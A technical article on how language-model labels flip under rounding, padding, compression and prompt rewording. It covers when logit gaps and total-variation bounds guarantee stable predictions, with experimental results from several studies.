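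Random noise can prevent a method from certifying any inputs when the label depends on a combination of parts. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* includes a test on hateful memes whose text and image are each harmless alone. A comparison method that kept only random parts of the text and image certified none of the memes at any setting, because the noise usually destroyed the combination that made the meme hateful.

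Training on noisy text helps, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune their model on masked prompts. Chen and colleagues instead use a repair step, which leaves the detector unchanged but needs a capable model. For masked requests and a Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius was 2.76 tokens when GPT-4o repaired the text and 1.82 when a diffusion language model did. The radius was zero with Vicuna or Llama-3, because these smaller models often failed to follow the instructions.

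### A few edits and a reworded prompt

The certificates cover only a few edits, but a user who rewords a prompt may change nearly all of it. "Please tell me whether this review is positive or negative" and "Is the reviewer happy or unhappy?" ask for almost the same thing, but turning one into the other takes nine word edits. A radius of nine would also cover every ten-word text that keeps one of the original words in its place. No useful classifier should give all those texts the same label, so better noise or more samples can't fix this as long as the certificate counts edits.

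The number of texts a certificate covers can be misleading, because almost all of them are nonsense and an ordinary paraphrase may still fall outside. Huang and colleagues report that a typical spam certificate with fixed-rate deletion covers more than 10³⁸ texts, and that AdaptDel+ increases this by about 30 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

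Even a small certified radius can include edits that change the correct label. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, and changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the correct answer. A valid certificate covering one-word changes to such a problem would guarantee that the classifier keeps its old answer even when that answer is now wrong.

Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens they could remove from each harmful request before it stopped being harmful. On average, a request stayed harmful after losing any 2.12 tokens. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the largest desirable radius for these short requests. The radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o repair exceeds the estimate, possibly because GPT-4o fills in the missing harmful words from context, so the detector flags requests that are no longer harmful.

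These certificates are much better suited to small changes in long texts, such as a spammer altering a few words in an email. Even there, AdaptDel+'s average radius is only about 5% of the average email's length.

Noise that swaps words within fixed groups of synonyms could cover more rewording. If the noise replaces each word with one drawn uniformly from its group, exchanging words within a group doesn't change the distribution of the noised text. The TV is then zero however many words change, just as random hue rotation cancels any earlier hue shift. But this works only for exchanges within a group, and people who reword a prompt also change its grammar and word order.

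## Experiments that change only the arithmetic or the compression

The cleanest tests of how label probabilities move keep the model and the text the same and change a single setting, such as the number format. Experimenters can run the model both ways, compare the two label distributions to calculate the gap and the total variation distance (TV), and check whether the top label flipped. They don't have to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing, as they would with a reworded prompt. Kasa and colleagues, and Wu and Xu, found that repeating a run under identical settings reproduced the logits exactly, so any difference between two runs came from the setting they had changed. Compression is a slightly less clean test because it usually alters the model's weights, but the text stays the same.

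These experiments measure how large real shifts are, how often labels flip and how much slack the bounds leave. They can't confirm or refute the basic theorem, because it already has a proof.

### Why rounding and batch size matter

Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of addition can change the sum. The bf16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a computer rounds every intermediate sum to bf16. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

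A language model adds up long lists of products in every layer, and the number of texts in a batch can change how the hardware splits these sums. The same text can therefore get slightly different logits when it is processed alone than when it is processed in a batch of 50.

The content of the other texts in a batch usually makes no difference. When Kasa and colleagues swapped those texts without changing the shape of the batch, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave identical results. The exception was a kind of 8-bit integer arithmetic that sets its rounding scale from the largest value in the batch, so one text with an unusually large value makes the rounding coarser for all the others. With this arithmetic, swapping the other texts in batches of 256 flipped 14 of 384 labels for classifiers built on GPT-2, an early language model.

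### Flips in 180 text classifiers

Kasa and colleagues trained four types of classifier in three sizes on five datasets, with three random seeds each. Two types use BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, and two use GPT-2. The table gives the flip rates for the 158 models that did clearly better than random guessing:

| What changed | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate in one comparison |
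|---|---|---|
| Length after padding | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Number format | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| Full precision on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |

The effect of batch size depends on the number format. At full precision, changing the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. Under bf16, the same kind of change moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability.

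The prediction that moved by 56.7 points kept its label. The basic theorem couldn't have guaranteed this, because twice the shift is more than 1 and no gap is that large. The classifier must have had at least three labels, since with two labels a move of more than 50 points always changes the top label.

Most flips under bf16 happened where the top two labels were nearly tied. The flip rate was 30.6% for logit gaps below 0.01 and 0.18% for gaps of 0.25 or more. In the bf16 comparisons that produced the 375 flips mentioned earlier, 56.5% of the predictions whose gap was at most twice the TV flipped. This condition was therefore a fairly good guide to flips, but calculating it required both runs.

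Kasa and colleagues also tested choosing which texts to recompute using only the first run. They classified 1,274 new texts in bf16, then recomputed at full precision those whose gap fell below a cutoff chosen on other texts. This covered 22% of the texts and caught all 44 flips. The result supports using the gap as a practical filter, although the cutoff isn't proven to catch every flip and the texts used to choose it contained few flips.

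One of the GPT-2 types flipped more often than the others. It calculates the probability of the whole text under each label by adding up a score for every token. If rounding changes each token's score by at most ε, each label's total for a text of L tokens can change by up to Lε, so the top label's lead can shrink by up to 2Lε. A classifier that reads its scores from a single position, with the same error of ε, can lose at most 2ε of its lead. In one experiment, Kasa and colleagues cut 256 film reviews to different lengths and changed the batch size under bf16. As the length rose from 32 to 256 tokens, the largest logit change grew from 0.41 to 1.53 and the number of flips from 2 to 7.

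### Padding changes the input

Padding flipped far more labels than rounding because it gave some models a different input. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token based on the token's position. If a five-token review has three filler tokens on its left, its tokens occupy positions 3 to 7, counting from zero. With seven filler tokens, the same five tokens occupy positions 7 to 11 and get different vectors, even though the model ignores the filler.

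Changing the padded length flipped 20.1% of the GPT-2 classifiers' labels. It flipped none of the BERT classifiers' labels, which were computed with padding on the right, so the words kept their positions. Left padding alone doesn't cause flips. Qwen3, a newer language model, was padded on the left like GPT-2, but it uses only the distances between tokens, and none of its 29,463 labels flipped.

Kasa and colleagues confirmed the cause by training GPT-2 classifiers with the real words numbered from zero, regardless of padding. No labels flipped in 25,986 comparisons. When they switched the same models back to the padded position numbers, 5,769 labels flipped.

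A wide gap gave much less protection against padding than against changing the number format or moving to the CPU. Among predictions with a logit gap of at least 4, which with two labels means a probability above 0.98, the number format and CPU changes caused no flips in 3.65 million comparisons, while padding flipped 51 of 46,006 two-label predictions and 312 of 74,745 with more labels. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit how far the probabilities can move when the input changes.

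A repair can also fail even when the flip rate is low. When Kasa and colleagues changed the numbering of trained GPT-2 models without retraining them, only one label in 29,463 flipped, but five of the fifteen models had started giving every text the same label.

### Small logit gaps in a larger language model

Wu and Xu tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 500 questions. They compared the probabilities for the first token of each answer, so every one of the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary counts as a label. This is how four versions differed from full precision:

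| Arithmetic | Average of the largest logit change | Average TV | Top tokens that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 0.6% |
| bf16 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 1.8% |
| bf16 with 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 0.036 | 4.4% |
| bf16 with extra rounding in attention | 2.07 | 0.071 | 7.4% |

The fp16 format also uses 16 bits but rounds eight times as finely as bf16, and the average logit changes and TVs differ by about the same factor. The extra rounding in the last row comes from a textbook way of computing attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. At full precision, switching between this method and the faster standard one never changed the top token.

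Batch size had about as much effect as the number format. In bf16, going from one prompt at a time to batches of 50 gave an average TV of 0.011 and flipped 1.0% of top tokens.

Wu and Xu checked their logit-based bounds on TV and KL across 14 pairs of programs and found no violations in 7,000 comparisons. The average TV was only about 7% of the average bound. The bound depends on the largest change among all 152,064 logits, while most of the probability belongs to a few tokens.

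The flips were concentrated at small logit gaps. With fp16, and with bf16 under standard attention, every flip occurred on one of the 39 prompts with a logit gap below 0.25. The bf16 version in the table flipped 23% of those prompts, but only 1.8% of all prompts. With 8-bit weights, flips also occurred at gaps between 0.25 and 1, but not on any of the 376 prompts with larger gaps. The extra rounding in attention flipped 2.7% of those 376 prompts.

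The certificate would still be conservative. In the bf16 version from the table, no logit moved by more than 0.8. If someone had proved that limit in advance, the logit rule would guarantee the top token only for gaps above 1.6, more than six times the largest gap at which a flip could occur in this test. The median gap was 2.31, so more than half of the prompts would still qualify.

### From one token to a whole answer

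Even flip rates this low can change many written answers, because a model picks hundreds of tokens per answer and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would stay the same only 37% of the time.

The logit rule extends to whole answers when the model always writes its most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Kasa and colleagues prove that two runs write the same text as long as the logit gap at every step is more than twice the largest logit change. Once one token differs, the runs have different inputs and the guarantee no longer applies. In a small test with three prompts, changing the batch size made GPT-2 in bf16 write a different token within 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed by the end. At full precision, all the tokens stayed the same.

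*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 and fp16 on longer answers to math and programming problems. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gave different answers in the two formats for 59% to 70% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark. Across six models, the range was 49% to 100%. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers.

Answers with different text can still reach the same result. On the math problems, 41% of TinyLlama's answers were identical in bf16 and fp16, but 58% ended with the same number. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers were right in only one format, nine in bf16 and ten in fp16, so overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 27% in bf16 and 28% in fp16.

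Du and colleagues then recomputed the last layer at full precision whenever the logit gap fell below 0.001. This raised the share of identical math answers from 41% to 63% and took less than 4% more time.

The rule would have triggered on only 30 of the 59 answers that originally differed, and it made 22 of them agree. The other 29 had larger gaps where the two versions first diverged, which is unsurprising because Du and colleagues estimate that the typical logit changes by about 0.026 between the formats, far more than the cutoff. The top two logits were exactly tied in 30 of the 59 cases, so the cutoff probably caught little besides ties. Recomputing at every step didn't work better. It took about 2.5 times as long and made only 60% of the answers agree, because it also changed tokens on which the two formats had agreed.

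### Flip rate and average TV in compressed models

Compression makes a model smaller or faster, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits or setting some of them to zero. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the changes included several kinds of rounding, the removal of weights or whole layers, and random noise.

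Both models read the same fixed text and predict the next token at every position, so an early flip can't affect later positions the way it would if the models were writing their own answers.

The share of positions where the top token flipped was close to the average TV. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. If a compressed model has an average TV of 0.03, about 3% of its top tokens will probably differ from the original's. The ratio was about 1.00 on solutions to math problems and 1.21 on ordinary prose.

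This relationship is an observation, and the theorem alone gives a much weaker limit. Let F(h) be the share of positions with a gap below h. Felicio proves that for any h above zero,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 · (average TV)/h

The proof divides the positions into two groups:

1. Positions with a gap below h might all flip. They make up a share F(h) of the total.
2. A position with a gap of at least h can flip only if its own TV is at least h/2, by the basic theorem.
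3. By Markov's inequality, the share of positions with a TV of at least h/2 is at most the average TV divided by h/2.

Raising h increases the first term and reduces the second, so an intermediate h gives the tightest bound. Suppose the average TV is 0.05 and 15% of positions have a gap below 0.6. With h = 0.6, the bound on the flip rate is 0.15 + 0.1/0.6, or about 32%. The measured ratio suggests a flip rate of only about 5%.

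Felicio found no violation, and the flip rates were typically 16% of the bound. They would reach the bound only if every position with a small gap flipped, however little its probabilities moved, and all of the movement went to positions with wider gaps, in amounts just large enough to flip them. Real compression spreads its effects over many positions, including confident ones that don't flip, and about half of the changes at positions with small gaps widen the gap. The bound is even looser for milder compression, because the flip rate falls in proportion to the average TV while the bound falls roughly with its square root.

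### Why the ratio is close to one

A simplified case with only two possible tokens explains the ratio. Suppose the logit gaps are spread evenly, so that each unit of gap contains a share ρ of the positions. Suppose also that compression widens or narrows each gap by a small amount d, with equal probability.

1. A token flips if its gap is less than d and the change narrows it. The first condition holds for a share ρd of positions and the second for half of those, so the flip rate is ρd/2.
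2. The TV at one position is the change in the top token's probability. This is about d times the slope of the curve that relates that probability to the logit gap.
3. Adding up the slope over all gaps gives the total rise of the curve, from a probability of 1/2 at a gap of zero to nearly 1 at large gaps. The average TV is therefore also ρd/2.

Real models differ from this case in two ways. Small logit gaps are more common than larger ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel. Both effects are stronger in text with many plausible next words.

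As a further check, Felicio predicted the ratios by assuming that random noise changed each logit independently. The calculation used the original model's probabilities and, from each compressed copy, only the KL divergence. The predicted ratios were off by about 4% on average, which suggests that most compression methods act much like random noise on the logits. A method that systematically pushed the runner-up ahead could produce many more flips for the same TV.

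### Why KL is harder to compare

Reports on compressed models usually give the average KL divergence. For one model on one collection of texts, Felicio found that the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of this average. But the ratio between the flip rate and that square root varied fourfold across models and texts.

The main reason is that KL gives a lot of weight to a few large changes. Suppose one compressed model has a KL of 0.01 at every position, while another has a KL of 1 at 1% of positions and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01. At a single position, TV was typically about half the square root of KL, so the average TV would be about 0.05 for the first model and 0.005 for the second. The expected flip rates therefore differ by a factor of ten.

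This can put compressed models in the wrong order. Felicio looked at all pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the one with more flips had the lower divergence:

| Compared results | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

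KL is therefore good for ranking compressed versions within a single test, but unreliable for comparing numbers from different reports. If both models are available, counting the flips directly takes no more compute and avoids the problem.

### Tests on code

Felicio wrote down predictions before testing the models on Python programs. For eight models from the main study, the ratio of flips to TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. The predictions about KL did much worse. The estimated conversion factor fell outside its 15% tolerance for five of the eight models, and different compression methods no longer followed the same curve. Their flip rates deviated from it by a median of 7.5%, and by 43% in one case, compared with a median of 2.4% on the earlier texts. The median deviation on code was 2.7% when flip rates were measured against TV instead of KL.

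In a later test on three models from outside the study, the TV ratio also missed some predictions. Felicio had set a minimum of 0.99 in advance, but on code the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and just below the minimum, to 0.987, for Granite. When Felicio used the ratio from one kind of text to predict flips on another, the median error was between 9.5% and 15.6%, depending on the model. The same method with KL was off by 34% to 53%. TV predicts flips better than KL, but a ratio of one is only an approximation.

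The flip rate also doesn't measure how much harm the flips do. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on math problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Uses inside text generation

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a smaller one propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. With greedy decoding, the system keeps a proposed token only if it is also the large model's top token, so every flip between the two models slows decoding. If the models sample tokens at random instead, the standard method keeps a proposal with probability exactly 1 − TV.

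Felicio measured the average TV between pairs of models on fixed text and used it to predict how many proposals the system would keep under greedy decoding. In tests with vLLM, a program for running language models, these predictions were off by 1.1% to 2.4% on average. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on math and 18% to 22% on code. A wrong prediction affects only speed, because the large model still checks every token.

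Other methods use a gap to decide when to stop or how many tokens to write at once. EDIT, the early-stopping method from Hsieh and colleagues, applies the half-gap rule to its last n steps. If the KL divergence between consecutive steps stayed below δ, the total TV over those steps is at most n√(δ/2). This certificate covers only those past steps, and the settings used in the benchmarks were too loose to satisfy it.

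In tests, EDIT cut the number of steps by 12% to 68%. Accuracy rose from 20.7% to 31.6% on one set of number puzzles but fell from 81.2% to 76.2% on long answers to math problems. Both differences show that stopping early often changed the final answer, and the certificate doesn't cover such changes.

*Fast-dLLM++* has a more useful condition for filling in several blanks at once, because it applies before the model commits to the words. The earlier example with two blanks extends to any number. If the best word for each blank has probability p, the chance that at least one of n best words is wrong is at most n(1 − p), so the combination of best words has a probability of at least 1 − n(1 − p). Any other combination differs in at least one blank, so its probability is at most 1 − p. The best words therefore form the most probable combination if

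(n + 1)(1 − p) < 1

The condition allows the model to fill in eight blanks at once at p = 0.9 and 98 at p = 0.99. It assumes that the model's probabilities for the separate blanks are consistent with a single joint distribution.

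## Theory and experiments on changed prompts

Rewording a prompt's instructions, adding new instructions or adding worked examples gives a new label distribution for the same input text. Without added noise, no general theorem gives an advance bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new distributions.

Rewording a prompt can change many labels even when the meaning stays the same. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a language model judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. A second model then reworded the instructions in three ways, which left 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels unchanged.

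### Where the bound is missing

As with images, the data-processing inequality gives no useful bound without noise, and measuring the TV directly means running both prompts.

The model's last layer computes each label's logit by multiplying an internal vector, the hidden state, by that label's weight vector. For a rival label's logit to match the top label's, the hidden state has to move by at least the difference between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. With a logit gap of 0.69 and weight vectors 0.5 apart, this lower bound is about 1.4. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call the smallest such bound over all rival labels the geometric margin.

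Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound, which estimates how far the hidden state can move before the output probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance. The measure doesn't guarantee that the top label stays the same, because it uses a linear approximation and the tolerance isn't tied to the gap.

Neither measure bounds how far a reworded prompt moves the hidden state. A rewording can replace many tokens at once, and the effects pass through every layer. A Lipschitz constant for the whole network would bound this movement, but Zhou and colleagues note that some operations in language models may not have such a constant.

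### Prompts made of examples

The most closely related theory is about prompts that consist of worked examples, such as several labeled reviews followed by a new review. Language models can often do a task after reading such a prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A prompt that lists unrelated reviews and their labels doesn't look like ordinary training text, so Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat it as a shift away from the training distribution. They assume that training text is a mixture of tasks, each with its own distribution of text. An ideal model of this mixture averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by how well it explains the prompt.

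The theorem compares two gaps. One is the gap Δ in the right task's own label distribution for the new review. The other is the gap in the ideal model's label distribution after it has read k examples. The theorem has four assumptions about the mixture:

- **Near independence:** within each task, two texts separated by a line break are almost independent. The product of their separate probabilities, divided by their joint probability, lies between c₁ and 1/c₁, and c₁ = 1 means exact independence.
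- **No impossible tokens:** every task gives every token a probability above c₂ in every context.
- **No very rare tasks:** every task makes up at least a share c₃ of the mixture.
- **Distinguishable tasks:** for a single example, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the right task and any other is more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)).

With enough randomly drawn examples, the remaining gap is then very likely to be more than

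Δ/2 − (1 − c₁²)

If the examples are exactly independent, at least half of the gap remains. For a review with a gap of 0.3, that means a gap of at least 0.15. With c₁ = 0.95, the guaranteed gap falls to about 0.05, and with c₁ = 0.9 there is no guarantee.

The proof has four steps:

1. Each example multiplies the odds of a wrong task against the right one by the ratio of the probabilities that the two tasks give to that example. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.
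2. On average, each example lowers the log-odds of the wrong task by the KL divergence. The unnatural joins between examples can raise them by at most 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) per example.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. With high probability, k examples therefore multiply the odds of the wrong task by less than exp(−(k/2) · (KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)))).
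4. This factor shrinks toward zero as k grows. Once the wrong tasks' combined weight is below Δ/4 of the right task's weight, they can remove at most half of the gap. Imperfect independence can remove at most 1 − c₁² more.

(One line of the printed proof has a wrong sign. Using the same bound for the denominator that both labels share repairs it whenever the guaranteed gap is positive.)

With exact independence, adding examples can bring the remaining gap as close to Δ as desired, so the one-half is not a real limit. The theorem also holds if the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can identify the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in this setting the examples mainly help the model recognize a task it has already learned.

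### The role of model error

A real model approximates the ideal one. Suppose its probability for any next token differs from the ideal model's by at most e. Then the two models have the same top label if the remaining gap is more than 2e, by the same argument as the basic guarantee.

The main theorem guarantees this for inputs whose original gap is at least 8e, provided every gap is at least 4(1 − c₁²). Imperfect independence then removes at most a quarter of the gap, so at least a quarter remains, which is at least 2e. With e = 0.01 and c₁ = 0.99, both conditions require a gap of about 0.08. With c₁ = 0.9, the second condition requires a gap of 0.76.

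If the gap is below 8e, the model may choose a different label, but this lowers accuracy only slightly because that label is almost as likely to be correct. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy close to the best possible.

For larger gaps, the theorem covers one kind of prompt change. If two prompts each contain enough random examples of the same task, both very probably lead to the task's own top label, so swapping the examples doesn't change the predicted label.

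The number of examples needed can be very large, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ is below 1/50,000, so the tasks must differ by a KL divergence of at least 87 per example. Examples of eight tokens or fewer can't differ by enough. Suppose c₂ is 1/100,000, the examples are independent and 50 tokens long, and the KL divergence is 150. The formula in the proof then gives about 700 examples for 95% confidence. Nobody knows these constants for real language, and the theorem doesn't cover reworded instructions.

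### An earlier result without a finite number of examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already proved a similar result for a narrower kind of mixture. Each task is a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving between unseen states and producing a token at each one. Their condition for telling the right task θ* from another task θ is

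Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the token positions in one example and measures how much evidence the example gives against the wrong task. The right-hand side bounds how much the unusual starts and separators can mislead the model. It doesn't depend on the examples' length, but longer examples can add more evidence.

In the earlier theorems, a small KL divergence between two label distributions guaranteed that the top label stayed the same. Here the KL divergence is between tasks, and it has to be large so that the model can rule out the wrong tasks.

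A separate assumption is closer to the basic guarantee. An example in the prompt may begin in a different hidden state from text that follows a separator in training. The assumption requires the total variation distance between these two distributions of starting states to be less than a quarter of the gap.

Under these conditions, the model's top label approaches the right task's top label as the number of examples goes to infinity. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, and they give no guarantee for a finite prompt. Wies and colleagues removed both limitations. On a small artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but their order also affected the results.

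### Flips after small edits to French text

Experiments can test whether a wide gap protects a label in practice. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,360 French questions from seven tasks, each with two to five possible answers. The edits removed apostrophes or accents, or added typing errors, in about 5% to 10% of the words. A lighter version changed about half as many words.

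The lighter edits flipped 3.2% to 7.7% of labels, and the heavier ones 4.5% to 11.5%. To relate flips to the gap, the researchers sorted each model's originally correct answers by gap and divided them into four equal groups. Their counts give these rates for the heavier edits:

| Model | All labels that flipped | Correct answers that became wrong, quarter with smallest gaps | Correct answers that became wrong, other three quarters |
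|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.9% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.5% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.7% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

A small gap is clearly a warning sign, but most answers stayed correct even in the first group. Many of the flips again do not show up in overall accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, 2.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

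These results don't give a safe gap for every model. Yu and colleagues also rescaled each model's probabilities to better match its accuracy, which changed the gaps but none of the labels. The edits were also much milder than a full rewording.

### Flips after real rewording

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) covers reworded questions about medical images. On one dataset, rewording flipped 74% of the original model's predictions, although its accuracy was 78.7%. Additional training reduced the flips to 13% (114 of 861).

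The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. With two labels, high entropy means a small gap between their probabilities. A randomly chosen prediction that flipped had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one about 82% of the time.

Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the predictions cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%, but more than a third of the flips were among the predictions that remained. Uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the other labels won't flip.

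### Changed verdicts from a language-model judge

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may occur even when the wording stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. GPT-4.1 scored each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average of the two scores determined whether the result was a win, a tie or a loss.

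Yorke ran the judge with its default instructions and with seven other sets, and repeated every set unchanged. With the default instructions, an unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the results. The table groups the prompts by the size of their average score in a separate run:

| Size of the average score | Results changed by an unchanged rerun | Extra changes under new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 points |
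| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 points |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 points |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 points |

The last column averages over the seven other sets of instructions. It subtracts the changes expected from rerunning the default and the alternative instructions.

The 43.4% at a score of zero is the clearest reason not to attribute every changed label to a changed prompt. Random sampling was turned off, but numerical noise can still alter a hosted model's output. An experiment on rewording therefore needs to rerun the unchanged prompts for comparison.

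The score is not a probability gap. Its scale explains part of the pattern, because only a score of exactly zero counts as a tie and any movement away from zero changes the result. But new instructions still caused 10.3 percentage points of extra changes among the prompts with the strongest verdicts. Some instructions also changed the judging criteria or removed the request for reasoning, which are larger changes than a paraphrase.

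### Disturbances inside the model

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, disturbed a model's internal state directly. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to simulate a five-member committee discussing health policy. The model always wrote the most probable next token, and an undisturbed rerun reproduced the text exactly.

At selected tokens, they added a vector to the internal state late in the network. The vector's length ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the state's length. They then checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed, and they call such a change a branch.

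Disturbances at tokens with a small logit gap caused branches in 604 of 5,120 cases (11.8%). Disturbances at tokens with a large logit gap caused none in 2,560 cases. Excluding the two largest disturbance sizes, the counts were 142 of 3,840 for small gaps and 0 of 1,920 for large gaps.

The 2,560 cases come from only five token positions, each disturbed in many ways, so the count of zero is less conclusive than it looks. In tests on other policy questions, 3 of 1,820 large-gap cases branched, all at the largest disturbance.

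Direction also mattered, as disturbances chosen to narrow the logit gap caused branches in 43.3% of cases, compared with 2.5% for disturbances of the same size, at the same positions, chosen to widen it. The gap alone doesn't indicate whether rewording a prompt will narrow or widen it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai don't treat their disturbances as a model of prompt edits, so the branch rates don't estimate how often rewording flips a label.

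### A certificate for random variants

Without a bound on every possible rewording, one alternative is to sample variants of the prompt and limit how often a new variant from the same source can fail. Zhou and colleagues did this by comparing an input's geometric margin with the changes that random variants cause. The version that certified the most inputs uses Chebyshev's inequality. It certifies an input if

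margin > −(average change) + √(variance of the change / φ)

The average change is negative if the variants usually bring the input closer to a flip. The square root is the safety term, and φ is the permitted failure ratio. With φ = 0.1, the safety term is about 3.16 standard deviations. For an input with a margin of 1.4, an average change of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 + 3.16 × 0.3, or about 1.25, so the input passes.

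A failure ratio of 0.1 means that the model can answer this input incorrectly under at most 10% of the variants from this source, weighted by how often they occur. The margin is measured from the correct label, so the certificate covers correctness as well as stability, and computing it generally requires the true label. Measuring from the top label instead would certify only stability.

The inequality also requires the true average and variance. Estimates from a few variants may be wrong, and a strict certificate would have to allow for that error.

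Zhou and colleagues tested three models on nine tasks, using 200 inputs per task and 200 variants per input. One kind of variant changed the layout of the prompt. The other added typing errors, lookalike characters or markup. They also tried a correction that estimates the average shift in the logits and subtracts it. These are the average shares of inputs certified at φ = 0.1:

| Model | Layout changes | Layout changes, corrected | Text changes | Text changes, corrected |
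|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Accuracy on variants of the certified inputs was close to 100%, well above the required 90%. The correction lowered average accuracy on the original prompts by about 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the kind of variant. The variants had already reduced accuracy on these tasks, so the shares of inputs certified might be higher on other tasks.

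A second version of the certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality and the full range of possible changes. This version has little value at φ = 0.1, because its safety term is 1.07 times that range. An input that passes can't fail anywhere within the range, so comparing the margin with the worst possible change would certify at least as many inputs.

The certificate doesn't cover a worst-case prompt that someone has chosen. If 1,000 variants are equally likely, 100 of them could give the wrong answer without violating the guarantee, and an attacker needs only one. If exactly 10% fail, ten random attempts will include at least one failure about 65% of the time. A user who always writes in one of the failing styles could get the wrong answer every time.

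### Ten rewordings of a sentiment prompt

Suppose a review has the label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the original prompt, so no rewording with a TV below 0.15 can flip its label. A paraphrasing program produces ten random rewordings, and running the classifier on them gives these TVs:

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.13

All ten are below 0.15, so "positive" stayed on top each time. The average is 0.06. An eleventh rewording, not yet tested, allows only limited conclusions:

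| Claim about an unseen rewording | Justified? |
|---|---|
| Its TV will be at most 0.13. | No. The largest value seen so far is not a bound. |
| It can't flip the label, because the average TV is only 0.06. | No. An average allows individual values above 0.15. |
| If it comes from the same program, it will probably keep the label. | Yes, with 95% confidence that at most 26% of the program's rewordings flip it. |
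| If a user or an attacker writes it, the 26% limit still applies. | No. The sample represents only the program's rewordings. |
| It will keep the label of another review with the same gap. | No. The same rewording may move that review's probabilities further. |
| If someone proves that its TV is below 0.15, it will keep the label. | Yes, by the basic guarantee. |

The 26% limit follows from the ten stable labels alone. If more than 26% of the program's rewordings flipped the label, ten random rewordings would all leave it unchanged less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 299 random rewordings that all leave the label unchanged.

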